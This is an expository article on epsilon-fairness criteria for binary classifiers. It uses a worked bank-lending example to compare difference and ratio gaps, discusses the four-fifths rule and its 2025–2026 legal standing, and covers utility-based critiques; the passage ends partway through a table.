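# Epsilon-fairness for classifiers: what the criterion measures and when its verdict misleads

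## What epsilon-fairness requires of a classifier

Epsilon-fairness is a criterion for judging whether a classifier treats two groups of people alike. A classifier here is an automated rule that gives each person one of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, or admitting or turning away a university applicant. An auditor chooses a statistic of the decisions, such as the share of a group that the rule accepts, and calculates it for each group. The classifier is epsilon-fair if the two figures differ by no more than a small tolerance, epsilon (ε), that the auditor has fixed beforehand.

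The criterion comes from research on machine learning, where much of the work on discrimination compares group averages. A well-known example is COMPAS, which American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, cite the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of a set of COMPAS scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend in the following two years, 44.85% of African-Americans had received a high risk score, against 23.45% of whites. In the same data, 56% of African-American defendants and 42% of white defendants did reoffend, so even an accurate tool would have given the two groups different average scores. Whether the tool looks fair depends on which of these figures an auditor compares and how large a gap the auditor tolerates.

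### The table behind the statistics

The decision about each person, written Ŷ, is 1 if favourable and 0 if not. The true outcome, written Y, is what the classifier tries to predict. It is 1 in the good case, such as repaying a loan or completing a degree, and 0 otherwise. Crossing Ŷ with Y gives a four-cell table for each group. By convention, group 0 is the standard group and group 1 is the protected group, whose possible disadvantage the auditor wants to detect.

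Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each group. The numbers are invented, but they will serve for most of the definitions.

| | Group 0, accepted | Group 0, refused | Group 1, accepted | Group 1, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 360 | 140 | 240 | 60 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 40 | 460 | 130 | 570 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 370 | 630 |

The acceptance rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision (400 of 1,000 in group 0, or 0.40). The base rate is the share whose true outcome is good, whatever the bank decides (500 of 1,000, or 0.50). The true positive rate is the acceptance rate among people who would repay (360 of 500, or 0.72), and the false positive rate is the acceptance rate among people who would default (40 of 500, or 0.08). The success rate among the accepted, also called the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people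 who repay. It divides the same 360 people by the 400 accepted, which gives 0.90.

Dividing each of a group's four cell counts by the group's size gives the joint distribution of decision and true outcome. For group 0, the four probabilities are 0.36, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.46. Every rate above can be computed from these probabilities. A single rate gives much less information. For example, a bank can have an acceptance rate of 0.40 whether all its borrowers repay or all default. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on such tables, and not on the applicants' other features or how the classifier works. All the criteria in this section are oblivious except one, which concerns data sets.

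A real bank could not fill in the whole table. It learns whether its borrowers repay, but nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) makes the same point about universities, which have no completion records for the applicants they turned away. Both institutions can still calculate acceptance rates and success rates among the accepted, but true and false positive rates require estimates of the missing cells.

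### One definition, several criteria

The most general statement of epsilon-fairness for two groups comes from Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, a paper that goes on to ask whether tighter tolerances make people better off. Let g be some function of how the classifier performs on a person. Let A₀ and A₁ be conditions that select the members of group 0 and group 1 who count in the comparison. The classifier is epsilon-fair if

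|E[g | A₁] − E[g | A₀]| ≤ ε,

where E[g | A₁] is the average of g over the selected members of group 1, and likewise for group 0. A larger epsilon loosens the requirement and a smaller one tightens it. At zero the averages must match exactly. Everything else depends on what one puts in for g and for the two conditions.

Suppose g is the decision Ŷ itself and everyone in each group counts. Because Ŷ is 1 or 0, its average is the acceptance rate, and the inequality becomes approximate demographic parity, which means the two groups' acceptance rates differ by at most epsilon. This criterion is easy to apply because it doesn't use true outcomes. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) use it for this reason in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*. In their running example, a lender approves 40% of the people who frequent certain places and 60% of everybody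 else, and the disparity is visible without knowing who deserved a loan.

If g is still the decision but the averages include only people whose true outcome is good, they become true positive rates, and the criterion becomes approximate equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the exact version, described it as a requirement that people who pay back their loans have an equal chance of getting one. Equalized odds, also theirs, adds the same requirement for people whose true outcome is bad, so false positive rates must match too. For approximate equalized odds, Hu and Chen's inequality has to hold twice, once among the people who would repay and once among those who would default, so the larger of the two gaps determines whether a classifier satisfies the criterion.

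Other choices of g give other criteria. If g is 1 whenever the decision and the true outcome disagree, the averages are overall error rates. Hu and Chen list approximate equality of these rates as another instance of the definition. If g is the true outcome and the averages include only accepted people, the inequality compares success rates among those accepted.

With the tolerance at 0.05, the bank's 2,000 decisions come out as follows.

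| Statistic | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (demographic parity) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 | pass |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | fail |
| False positive rate (with the row above, equalized odds) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.11 | fail |
| Overall error rate | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.01 | pass |
| Success rate among the accepted | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | fail |

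The classifier passes demographic parity even though one in ten accepted applicants in group 0 defaults, compared with more than one in three in group 1. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because it allows this. A lender can accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. They add that this can happen without ill will, when the lender has little data on one group and so predicts badly for it.

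The bank fails equal opportunity in the protected group's favour. It accepts 80% of the people in group 1 who would repay and only 72% of those in group 0. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so a "fail" doesn't show which group came off worse. The false positive rate, which is the share of future defaulters who get a loan, is more than twice as high in group 1 as in group 0. Whether these loans help or harm the borrowers depends on how defaulting affects them, which the rates in the table don't measure.

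The meaning of a tolerance also depends on the scale of g. Hu and Chen code their labels as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, so the average decision is twice the acceptance rate minus one, and every gap doubles. The bank's acceptance gap of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which fails at a tolerance of 0.05 even though no decision has changed.

### Comparing whole tables

An auditor can compare the two groups' full joint distributions instead of a single rate. Fadina and Schmidt define epsilon-fairness this way. They require some distance d between the groups' probability distributions to be below epsilon, and they call this condition (d, ε)-fairness. They leave the choice of d open.

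A common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their cell probabilities. In the bank's case, the four absolute differences are 0.12, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11. They add up to 0.40, so the distance is 0.20, four times the tolerance.

The event that produces this figure is "the applicant would repay", which has probability 0.50 in one group and 0.30 in the other. The total variation distance between the joint distributions can never be smaller than this gap in base rates, which the classifier cannot change. Even a perfect classifier, which accepted all 500 good applicants in group 0, all 300 in group 1 and nobody else, would score 0.20. No lending rule can pass at 0.05 in this population. A fail on the joint distribution may therefore reflect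 a difference between the applicants that existed before the bank made any decisions.

A distance of at most epsilon guarantees demographic parity at the same tolerance, because acceptance is itself an event, but it does not guarantee equal opportunity at that tolerance. If only 1% of people in each of two groups would repay, and a bank accepts all of these people in group 0, none of them in group 1, and nobody else, the distance between the joint distributions is 0.01, while the true positive rates are 1 and 0. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) raised a similar objection to tolerances on joint probabilities that also include group membership. If the tolerance is ten times the share of the population made up of good applicants from one group, a classifier can reject all of those applicants and still pass. They preferred conditional rates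 for that reason.

### Why exact equality is out of reach

One reason to allow a tolerance is that we can only estimate a classifier's true rates from a sample of people. Woodworth and colleagues argue that equal rates in the sample almost certainly do not mean equal rates in the population, so no one can ensure or verify exact equality. Fadina and Schmidt give the same reason for relaxing their condition from a distance of zero to a distance below epsilon.

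Arithmetic can also prevent a classifier from achieving exactly equal rates. Woodworth and colleagues consider a sample with two people in one group and three in the other, all with the same true outcome. The pair's acceptance rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the trio's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates agree only if the classifier accepts everyone or no one. Larger samples can have the same problem. With 500 and 300 good applicants, the bank's two groups can both reach any whole-percentage true positive rate. If group 0 had 499 good applicants instead, 499 and 300 would share no common factor, and the rates could match only at 0 and 1. Hardt and colleagues allow for randomised decisions, such as a lottery among borderline applicants, which can equalise the rates in expectation. Any particular batch of decisions will still show a small gap, however, and it would be unreasonable to call that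 gap discrimination.

Satisfying several criteria at once is harder. Hardt and colleagues observe that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In the bank's case, that classifier would accept applicants at rates of 0.50 and 0.30, a gap of 0.20, even though its true and false positive rates would be the same for both groups.

Imperfect classifiers face a tighter constraint. Morgan and Pass build on an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova had pointed out for two-valued decisions. For accepted applicants it can be written like this:

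(success rate ÷ default rate among the accepted) = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)).

For group 0, the left side is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, and the right side is 0.72 ÷ 0.08 × 1, also 9. Suppose the bank achieves exact equalized odds by matching group 0's true and false positive rates, 0.72 and 0.08, in group 1. It would accept 216 of the 300 good applicants in group 1 and 56 of the 700 bad ones. The success rate among those accepted would be 216 out of 272, or 0.79, still well short of 0.90. Group 1's acceptance rate would drop to 0.27, and the bank would fail demographic parity, which it used to pass, with a gap of 0.13.

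A tolerance reduces this conflict but does not remove it. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, the last factor in the identity is 1 for group 0 and 3/7 for group 1. If each group's accepted applicants include some who repay and some who default, the four rates in the identity must offset that difference, so at least one of them must differ between the groups by a factor of 1.24 or more. If an auditor sets small tolerances for all four, only a perfect or nearly perfect classifier can pass.

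### Where the idea came from, and what else the name means

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined statistical parity "up to bias" epsilon as a total variation distance of at most epsilon between two groups' distributions over decisions. The definition does not use true outcomes. With only two possible decisions, the distance equals the gap in acceptance rates, because it is half the sum of the acceptance and refusal gaps, which are equal. For the bank, this distance is 0.03, while the distance between the joint distributions is 0.20. Dwork and colleagues gave examples to show that parity is not sufficient for fairness, since individuals can still be treated plainly unfairly when it holds, and argued that similar people should receive similar decisions.

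The exact phrase "epsilon-fair" has an early use with a different meaning. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) applies it to a data set rather than a classifier. A data set is epsilon-fair if every possible algorithm for guessing a person's group from their other attributes has a balanced error rate above epsilon. The balanced error rate is the average of the error rates in the two groups, and it is 1/2 for blind guessing. A larger epsilon is therefore a stricter requirement, the reverse of the usual sense.

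The two meanings are nevertheless related. Suppose we guess each person's group from the bank's decision, group 0 if accepted and group 1 if refused. The guess is wrong for 37% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, a balanced error rate of 0.485. In general, an acceptance gap of δ yields a guesser with balanced error rate (1 − δ)/2. So if a data set is epsilon-fair in the sense of Feldman and colleagues, any classifier that uses only those other attributes has an acceptance gap below 1 − 2ε. Guaranteeing a gap under 0.05 requires their epsilon to be at least 0.475. A reader used to the common meaning might set it at 0.05, which would allow gaps of almost 0.90.

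Approximate versions of equalized odds followed soon after the exact one. Morgan and Pass note that Kleinberg and colleagues had proposed one that compares averages. In February 2017 Woodworth and colleagues called a classifier α-discriminatory if neither its true positive rates nor its false positive rates differ between groups by more than α. The bank meets this definition for any α of at least 0.11. Morgan and Pass define "ε-fair treatment" by the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' rates, so their epsilon is not interchangeable with a limit on differences such as α. The bank's false positive rates alone are 0.84 apart by their measure.

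The term then came closer to its present use. In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to have approximately the same average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, in each group. In a report published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a reviewer credited them with a formal definition of epsilon-fairness, under which a classifier makes about the same error in each group on people whose true outcome is good, but noted that an earlier paper had used the notion informally. Hu and Chen acknowledge that part of their set-up resembles Donini and colleagues'. Two surveys from 2020 widened the idea again. *Fairness in Machine Learning* extends it to numerical predictions and to sensitive attributes with many values, and *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* defines "almost fairness"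 as keeping any measure of dependence on the sensitive attribute under a threshold.

Fadina and Schmidt credit Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) with introducing epsilon-fairness in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, but the earlier papers do not support this. Kearns and colleagues call their tolerance gamma and apply it to a different quantity, the gap between a subgroup and the whole population, weighted by the subgroup's size. They also describe approximate parity of some statistic across groups as already the most common kind of fairness definition, and present their own advance as requiring it for a very large number of subgroups at once. Dwork and colleagues have a better claim to the plain two-group bound on acceptance rates, since their work came about six years earlier.

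## Measuring the gap as a difference or as a ratio

Hu and Chen's definition of epsilon-fairness subtracts one group's average from the other's. An auditor can divide one by the other instead, and this choice alone can turn a pass into a fail. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of a model that predicts reoffending. Among people who would not reoffend, it wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high-risk. These false positive rates differ by 0.01, well within a tolerance of 0.05, yet Black defendants are twice as likely to get the label by mistake. (A "positive" here is the high-risk label, so a false positive harms the person. For the bank in the previous section, a false positive was a loan to someone who would default.)

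Researchers may give little thought to whether they use a difference or a ratio. Yeh and colleagues spoke to five sets of authors who had trained models with one of the two measures and published at FAccT, a conference on algorithmic fairness, in 2021 and 2022. All five had used differences, simply because earlier papers did.

### How the two measures are related

To put both measures on a scale where 0 means equality, Yeh and colleagues work with one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger. We can call this the ratio gap. If the two groups' rates are M₀ and M₁, then

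ratio gap = 1 − (smaller rate ÷ larger rate) = |M₁ − M₀| ÷ (larger rate).

The ratio gap is therefore the ordinary difference divided by the larger rate. In the reoffending example it is 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5.

No rate is above 1, so dividing the difference by the larger rate never makes it smaller. A classifier with a ratio gap of at most 0.2 therefore has a difference of at most 0.2, and the limit is much tighter when the rates are low. If the larger rate is 0.02, the difference cannot exceed 0.004. One inequality in this part of the paper is the wrong way round, so a pass on the ratio seems to guarantee a pass at every smaller difference tolerance as well. Rates of 1 and 0.8 are a counterexample, because their ratio gap is 0.2 but their difference, also 0.2, fails at a tolerance of 0.1.

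A limit on the difference gives no such guarantee about the ratio. Rates of 0.001 and 0 are only 0.001 apart, but their ratio gap is 1, the largest possible value. Lowering the difference tolerance doesn't help, because some pair of rates near zero will still pass with a ratio gap of 1. Yeh and colleagues prove that if neither rate can fall below some floor a, a difference of d allows a ratio gap of at most d ÷ (a + d). The gap reaches this maximum when the smaller rate is exactly at the floor. To guarantee a ratio gap of 0.2 or less, an auditor would need a difference tolerance of 0.0025 if the floor is 0.01, but could allow 0.075 if the floor is 0.30.

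### Experiments on COMPAS and LIAR

Yeh and colleagues then looked at which combinations of difference and ratio gap arise on real data. They compared African-American and Caucasian defendants in the COMPAS data, and Democratic and Republican speakers in LIAR, a set of political statements labeled by whether each was a lie. They applied three definitions of fairness: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates (the share of actual positives that a model misses) and equal overall accuracy. They tested each definition with race or party among the model's inputs, and again after removing it and any features that could stand in for it.

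For each setting, Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million logistic regression models, which base a prediction on a weighted sum of the inputs, and drew the weights at random between −10 and 10. The two measures gave similar results for accuracy because the models' accuracies lay between about 0.3 and 0.7, where a difference of 0.05 always means a ratio gap between 0.07 and 0.14. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, so a small difference could come with almost any ratio gap. Removing race or party from the inputs ruled out most of the large differences in these error rates, but ratio gaps still ran from 0 to 1. They worry that such a model can meet a difference tolerance without any effort to make it fair.

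Models with random weights aren't deployed in practice, so they also trained models to be both accurate and fair. One method added a penalty for unfairness to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. They tried 100 settings of the balance between the two, with 100 random starting points for each. Penalizing the difference gap and penalizing the ratio gap produced models that fell along nearly the same line. The formula above helps explain this, since dividing the penalty by the larger rate only changes how heavily it counts.

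The other method used the Seldonian Toolkit, software that trains models to satisfy a fairness limit with high confidence. Yeh and colleagues ran it 1,000 times at each of six limits, from 0.2 down to 0.025. For false negative rates on COMPAS, models trained to a difference limit had widely varying ratio gaps, while those trained to a ratio limit fell on a straight line when the ratio gap was plotted against the difference. For false positive rates, the models trained to a ratio limit fell on two lines and had smaller ratio gaps than the other models at the same difference.

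They concluded that researchers should use the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also recommended that anyone who uses the difference report both figures.

### Should the ratio be the default?

The COMPAS result for false positive rates is less favourable to the ratio than it first appears. The ratio gap is the difference divided by the larger rate, so the models on the lower lines must have had higher false positive rates in the worse-off group than models with the same difference on the upper line. A developer can shrink a ratio gap by making mistakes more common. If the false positive rates in the reoffending example rose from 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.11 and 0.12, the ratio gap would drop from 0.5 to 0.08. The difference would still be 0.01, and in each group ten more of every hundred people who would not reoffend would get a high-risk label.

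A ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender accepts 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio gap for acceptances is about 0.01. The ratio gap for refusals, at 1% and 2%, is 0.5. The difference is 0.01 in both cases. Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity with true positive rates, whereas Yeh and colleagues use false negative rates for the same criterion. A group's true positive and false negative rates add up to 1, so the choice doesn't affect exact equality or differences, but it can change the verdict on a ratio.

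The bank's figures from the previous section show how much it can matter.

| Statistic | Difference | Ratio gap | Ratio gap for the opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (opposite: refusal rate) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| True positive rate (opposite: false negative rate) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| False positive rate (opposite: true negative rate) | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Error rate (opposite: accuracy) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
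| Success rate among the accepted (opposite: default rate among the accepted) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

With a ratio tolerance of 0.2, the bank passes equal opportunity if the auditor counts good applicants who get a loan, and fails if the auditor counts good applicants who are turned away. For applicants who would default, the bank fails if the auditor counts those who get a loan and passes if the auditor counts those who are turned away. An auditor could remove the ambiguity by requiring both ratio gaps to stay within the tolerance. The test would then be strict about rates near 1 as well as rates near 0, and the lender who accepts 99% of one group and 98% of the other would fail because its rejection rates are 1% and 2%.

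Because a ratio is strict near zero, it can show a large gap when the disparity affects very few people. Suppose a screening system checks a million people in each of two groups and wrongly flags one person in the first and three in the second. The ratio gap is 0.67, but the disparity is only two people and could easily be due to chance. Acceptance rates of 0.50 and 0.40 in groups of the same size have a ratio gap of only 0.2, but the disparity is 100,000 people. An auditor who ranks systems by ratio gap would investigate the screening system first. That order could still be right if a flag led to years in prison and a refusal to a minor inconvenience, but the auditor would need to know how severe each harm is, which neither the difference nor the ratio measures.

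The experiments thus support the advice to report both measures more strongly than they support using a ratio by default. If an auditor publishes the two underlying rates, readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio for either outcome.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical tolerance in this field is a ratio from American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (eCFR, 1978) for hiring tests and other selection procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact" if a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the terms used above, the rule sets a ratio tolerance of 0.2 on acceptance rates. The bank would pass,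 since 0.37 is 92.5% of 0.40.

The Guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if special recruitment has made the applicant pool unusual.

In 1979, the agencies explained in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* that the four-fifths figure was a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. To show why it could not settle every case, they imagined an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. If this excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants, the selection rates are 90% and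 96%. The employer passes with a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies said they would still find adverse impact, so they had recognised 45 years before Yeh and colleagues' paper that a ratio of selection rates can hide a large ratio of rejection rates.

In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 3 of 20 male applicants and 1 of 10 female applicants. The rates are 15% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the employer fails. The agencies considered four hires too few to support a finding. If the employer had hired one more woman, the women's rate would have been 20%, higher than the men's.

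Even a well-supported finding of adverse impact does not establish that an employer broke the law. The legal doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes how such a case proceeds. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

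The four-fifths rule covers only part of the first step of this test, because a ratio of selection rates does not identify the practice that caused the gap. Failing the rule also does not by itself establish liability, as *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. The city of New Haven discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters after minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, far below four-fifths. The Supreme Court held that the disparity alone gave the city no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case, and that discarding the results unlawfully discriminated against the candidates who had done well.

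### From a screening rule to a software setting

Computer scientists adopted the 0.8 threshold without most of these qualifications. Feldman and colleagues, whose data-set version of epsilon-fairness appeared in the previous section, defined disparate impact as an acceptance ratio of 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace how this metric entered the research literature as an imperfect stand-in for the four-fifths rule, was given the name of the whole legal doctrine of disparate impact, and then spread through fairness-measurement software. The vocabulary is still confused. *Common fairness metrics*, in the documentation for the widely used open-source toolkit Fairlearn, lists "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity.

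Several toolkits use 0.8 as a default. Aequitas accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 (the reciprocal of 0.8). The Python package dalex applies the same range to five statistics, including accuracy and the false positive rate, although the four-fifths rule covers only selection rates. The bank would fail on two of the five, its false positive rate and its success rate among the accepted. The package calls its threshold epsilon, but it is a minimum ratio, so raising it makes the test stricter. Fairlearn's metrics return a number without a verdict.

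The online demonstration of IBM's AI Fairness 360 uses two limits for acceptance rates, a ratio of at least 0.8 and a difference of at most 0.1. The two limits allow the same gap only when the higher rate is 0.5. A lender who accepts 5% of one group and 3% of another passes on the difference, which is 0.02, but fails on the ratio, which is 0.6. If the rates are 90% and 75%, the lender fails on the difference, which is 0.15, but passes on the ratio, which is 0.83. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 − ε is always at least as strict as requiring a difference of at most ε, but tools rarely use the same ε for both.

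### The rule's standing since April 2025

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact doctrine, which the four-fifths rule was meant to serve. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The EEOC went further and decided to stop investigations that relied on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

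On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued an opinion that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. The department presented the opinion as a step towards carrying out the executive order. The office argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and gave New Haven's exams as an example. It would require only that a practice be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are related to the job.

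The opinion never names the four-fifths rule. The office mainly objected that the Guidelines require an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact to carry out an elaborate study proving the process valid. But the rule helps determine which employers must do such a study, so a ratio below 0.8 would have far weaker consequences under the office's reading. The office also objected that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. This is a strong argument against requiring exact equality, but a weaker one against a rule that generally disregards gaps of up to a fifth.

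Former agency leaders have disputed the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated Title VII's bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the office for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

Agencies have acted on the opinion unevenly. The OPM, the government's personnel office, issued an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its regulations on federal hiring. But according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the White House office that reviews regulations extended its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements on 24 June 2026, about two weeks after the opinion. The approval now runs until 30 June 2029. The required records include the applicant data an employer would need to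 calculate selection rates by group.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued one, and no later report shows that it has. The withdrawal would not bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines.

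It would not repeal disparate-impact liability either. The EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule never had the force of a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also lacks the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices with a disparate impact.

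## How a small gap in probabilities can stand for a large loss

Neither a difference nor a ratio of rates measures how much a decision matters to the people it affects. *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) adds this by assigning a utility, a number for how good the result is for the person, to each combination of decision and true outcome. The paper argues that a classifier can satisfy epsilon-fairness at a tiny tolerance and still be "maximally unfair in the real-world context". A later revision keeps the framework and the central result.

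### From four utilities to one difference

The first index of each utility is the true outcome, and the second is the decision. For a lender, U₁₁ is the utility of an accepted applicant who repays, U₀₁ of an accepted applicant who defaults, U₁₀ of a refused applicant who would have repaid, and U₀₀ of a refused applicant who would have defaulted. The same four values apply to everyone in both groups, and they can be sums of money.

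A group's expected utility is the average over its members. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which uses the same set-up, compares averages instead of totals because groups can differ greatly in size. To calculate the average, we could multiply each utility by the share of the group in that cell of the table and add up the four products. Fadina and Schmidt rearrange this sum. Give every accepted person U₀₁, as if they would all default, and every refused person U₁₀, as if they would all have repaid. Then add U₁₁ − U₀₁ for each accepted person who does repay and U₀₀ − U₁₀ for each refused person who would have defaulted. For group s, this gives

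E_s[U] = U₁₀ + P_s(Ŷ = 1) × (U₀₁ − U₁₀) + P_s(Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) × (U₁₁ − U₀₁) + P_s(Y = 0, Ŷ = 0) × (U₀₀ − U₁₀).

The utility difference, UD, is the standard group's expected utility minus the protected group's. The lone U₁₀ cancels, which leaves three products:

UD = (U₁₁ − U₀₁) × PD(Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) + (U₀₀ − U₁₀) × PD(Y = 0, Ŷ = 0) + (U₀₁ − U₁₀) × PD(Ŷ = 1).

PD is a probability in group 0 minus the same probability in group 1. A positive UD means that the protected group is worse off on average, and Fadina and Schmidt call this disadvantage "not negligible" if it exceeds a threshold τ. Unlike the absolute gap in the usual definition of epsilon-fairness, UD has a sign, so an auditor can see which group is worse off.

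Suppose a loan from the bank in the first section is worth $10,000 to a borrower who repays it and costs a borrower who defaults $5,000, while a refusal is worth nothing either way. The groups differ by 0.12 in the probability of being accepted and repaying, and by 0.03 in the probability of being accepted. UD is 15,000 × 0.12 − 5,000 × 0.03, or $1,650. The average applicant gains $3,400 in group 0 and $1,750 in group 1, although the bank passed demographic parity at a tolerance of 0.05. The gap for people who are refused and would have defaulted does not affect UD, because both kinds of refusal have the same utility, so the bank can calculate UD without knowing what its refused applicants would have done.

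More people in group 0 can repay, so even a perfect classifier would give the groups different average gains, $5,000 and $3,000, and UD would rise to $2,000. The whole $1,650 therefore can't be attributed to the bank's classifier. Fadina and Schmidt set this problem aside by considering only people whose other characteristics are similar.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, use the same four utilities but let the auditor decide who has an equal moral claim and compare only those people. Among applicants who would repay, the average gain from the bank's decisions is $7,200 in group 0 and $8,000 in group 1, so the protected group is $800 ahead. Among applicants who would default, the average losses are $400 and $929. The protected group loses more because the bank gives loans to more of these applicants in that group.

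Baumann and colleagues also show that the familiar rates are special cases of expected utility. If every acceptance is worth 1 and every refusal 0, a group's expected utility is its acceptance rate. More generally, if acceptance is worth the same amount whatever the true outcome, UD is that amount multiplied by the gap in acceptance rates. A tolerance of 0.05 for demographic parity would then limit UD to 5% of that amount. This limit isn't guaranteed in the bank example, because a loan is worth $15,000 more to someone who repays than to someone who defaults.

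### The proposition and its proof

If two groups have the same joint distribution of decision and true outcome, every PD is zero, so UD is zero too, whatever the utilities. Fadina and Schmidt's central proposition is that for any number K, there are utilities that make UD at least K, even if the groups' distributions differ only slightly. The proposition assumes a nonzero gap between the groups in the probability of at least one of the two kinds of correct decision, which are accepting people whose true outcome is good and refusing people whose true outcome is bad.

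To prove this, suppose the share of people who are accepted and successful is larger in group 0 by g. We set U₀₁, U₁₀ and U₀₀ to zero, and U₁₁ to K ÷ g. Two of the three products are then zero, and the remaining one is (K ÷ g) × g, which equals K however small g is.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in group 0 are accepted and succeed, compared with 299 of every 1,000 in group 1, a gap of 0.001. If success after acceptance is worth $1,000,000 and every other outcome is worth nothing, UD is $1,000.

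The $1,000 in this example is an average. If group 1 has 100,000 members, then 100 of them miss out on $1,000,000 each, compared with a group of the same size that had group 0's rates, and the other 99,900 are unaffected. UD would also be $1,000 if every member of group 1 were $1,000 poorer, which would be a very different harm. An auditor might set tau at $2,000 because most people could absorb such a loss, and would then pass a classifier that costs a few people $1,000,000 each.

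The auditor could use a utility function in which each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. This wouldn't always give more weight to concentrated harm. If everyone starts with the same wealth, one person losing $1,000,000 would count for more than a thousand people losing $1,000 each, but one person missing a gain of $1,000,000 would count for less than a thousand people missing gains of $1,000 each.

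### Gaps that the proof does not cover

Fadina and Schmidt justify their assumption by stating, incorrectly, that for all the usual distances, any positive distance between the groups shows up in the correct decisions. Two groups can have the same shares of correct decisions and differ only in which errors the classifier makes.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay | 0.40 | 0.40 |
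| Refused, would default | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Refused, would repay | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Accepted, would default | 0.05 | 0.15 |

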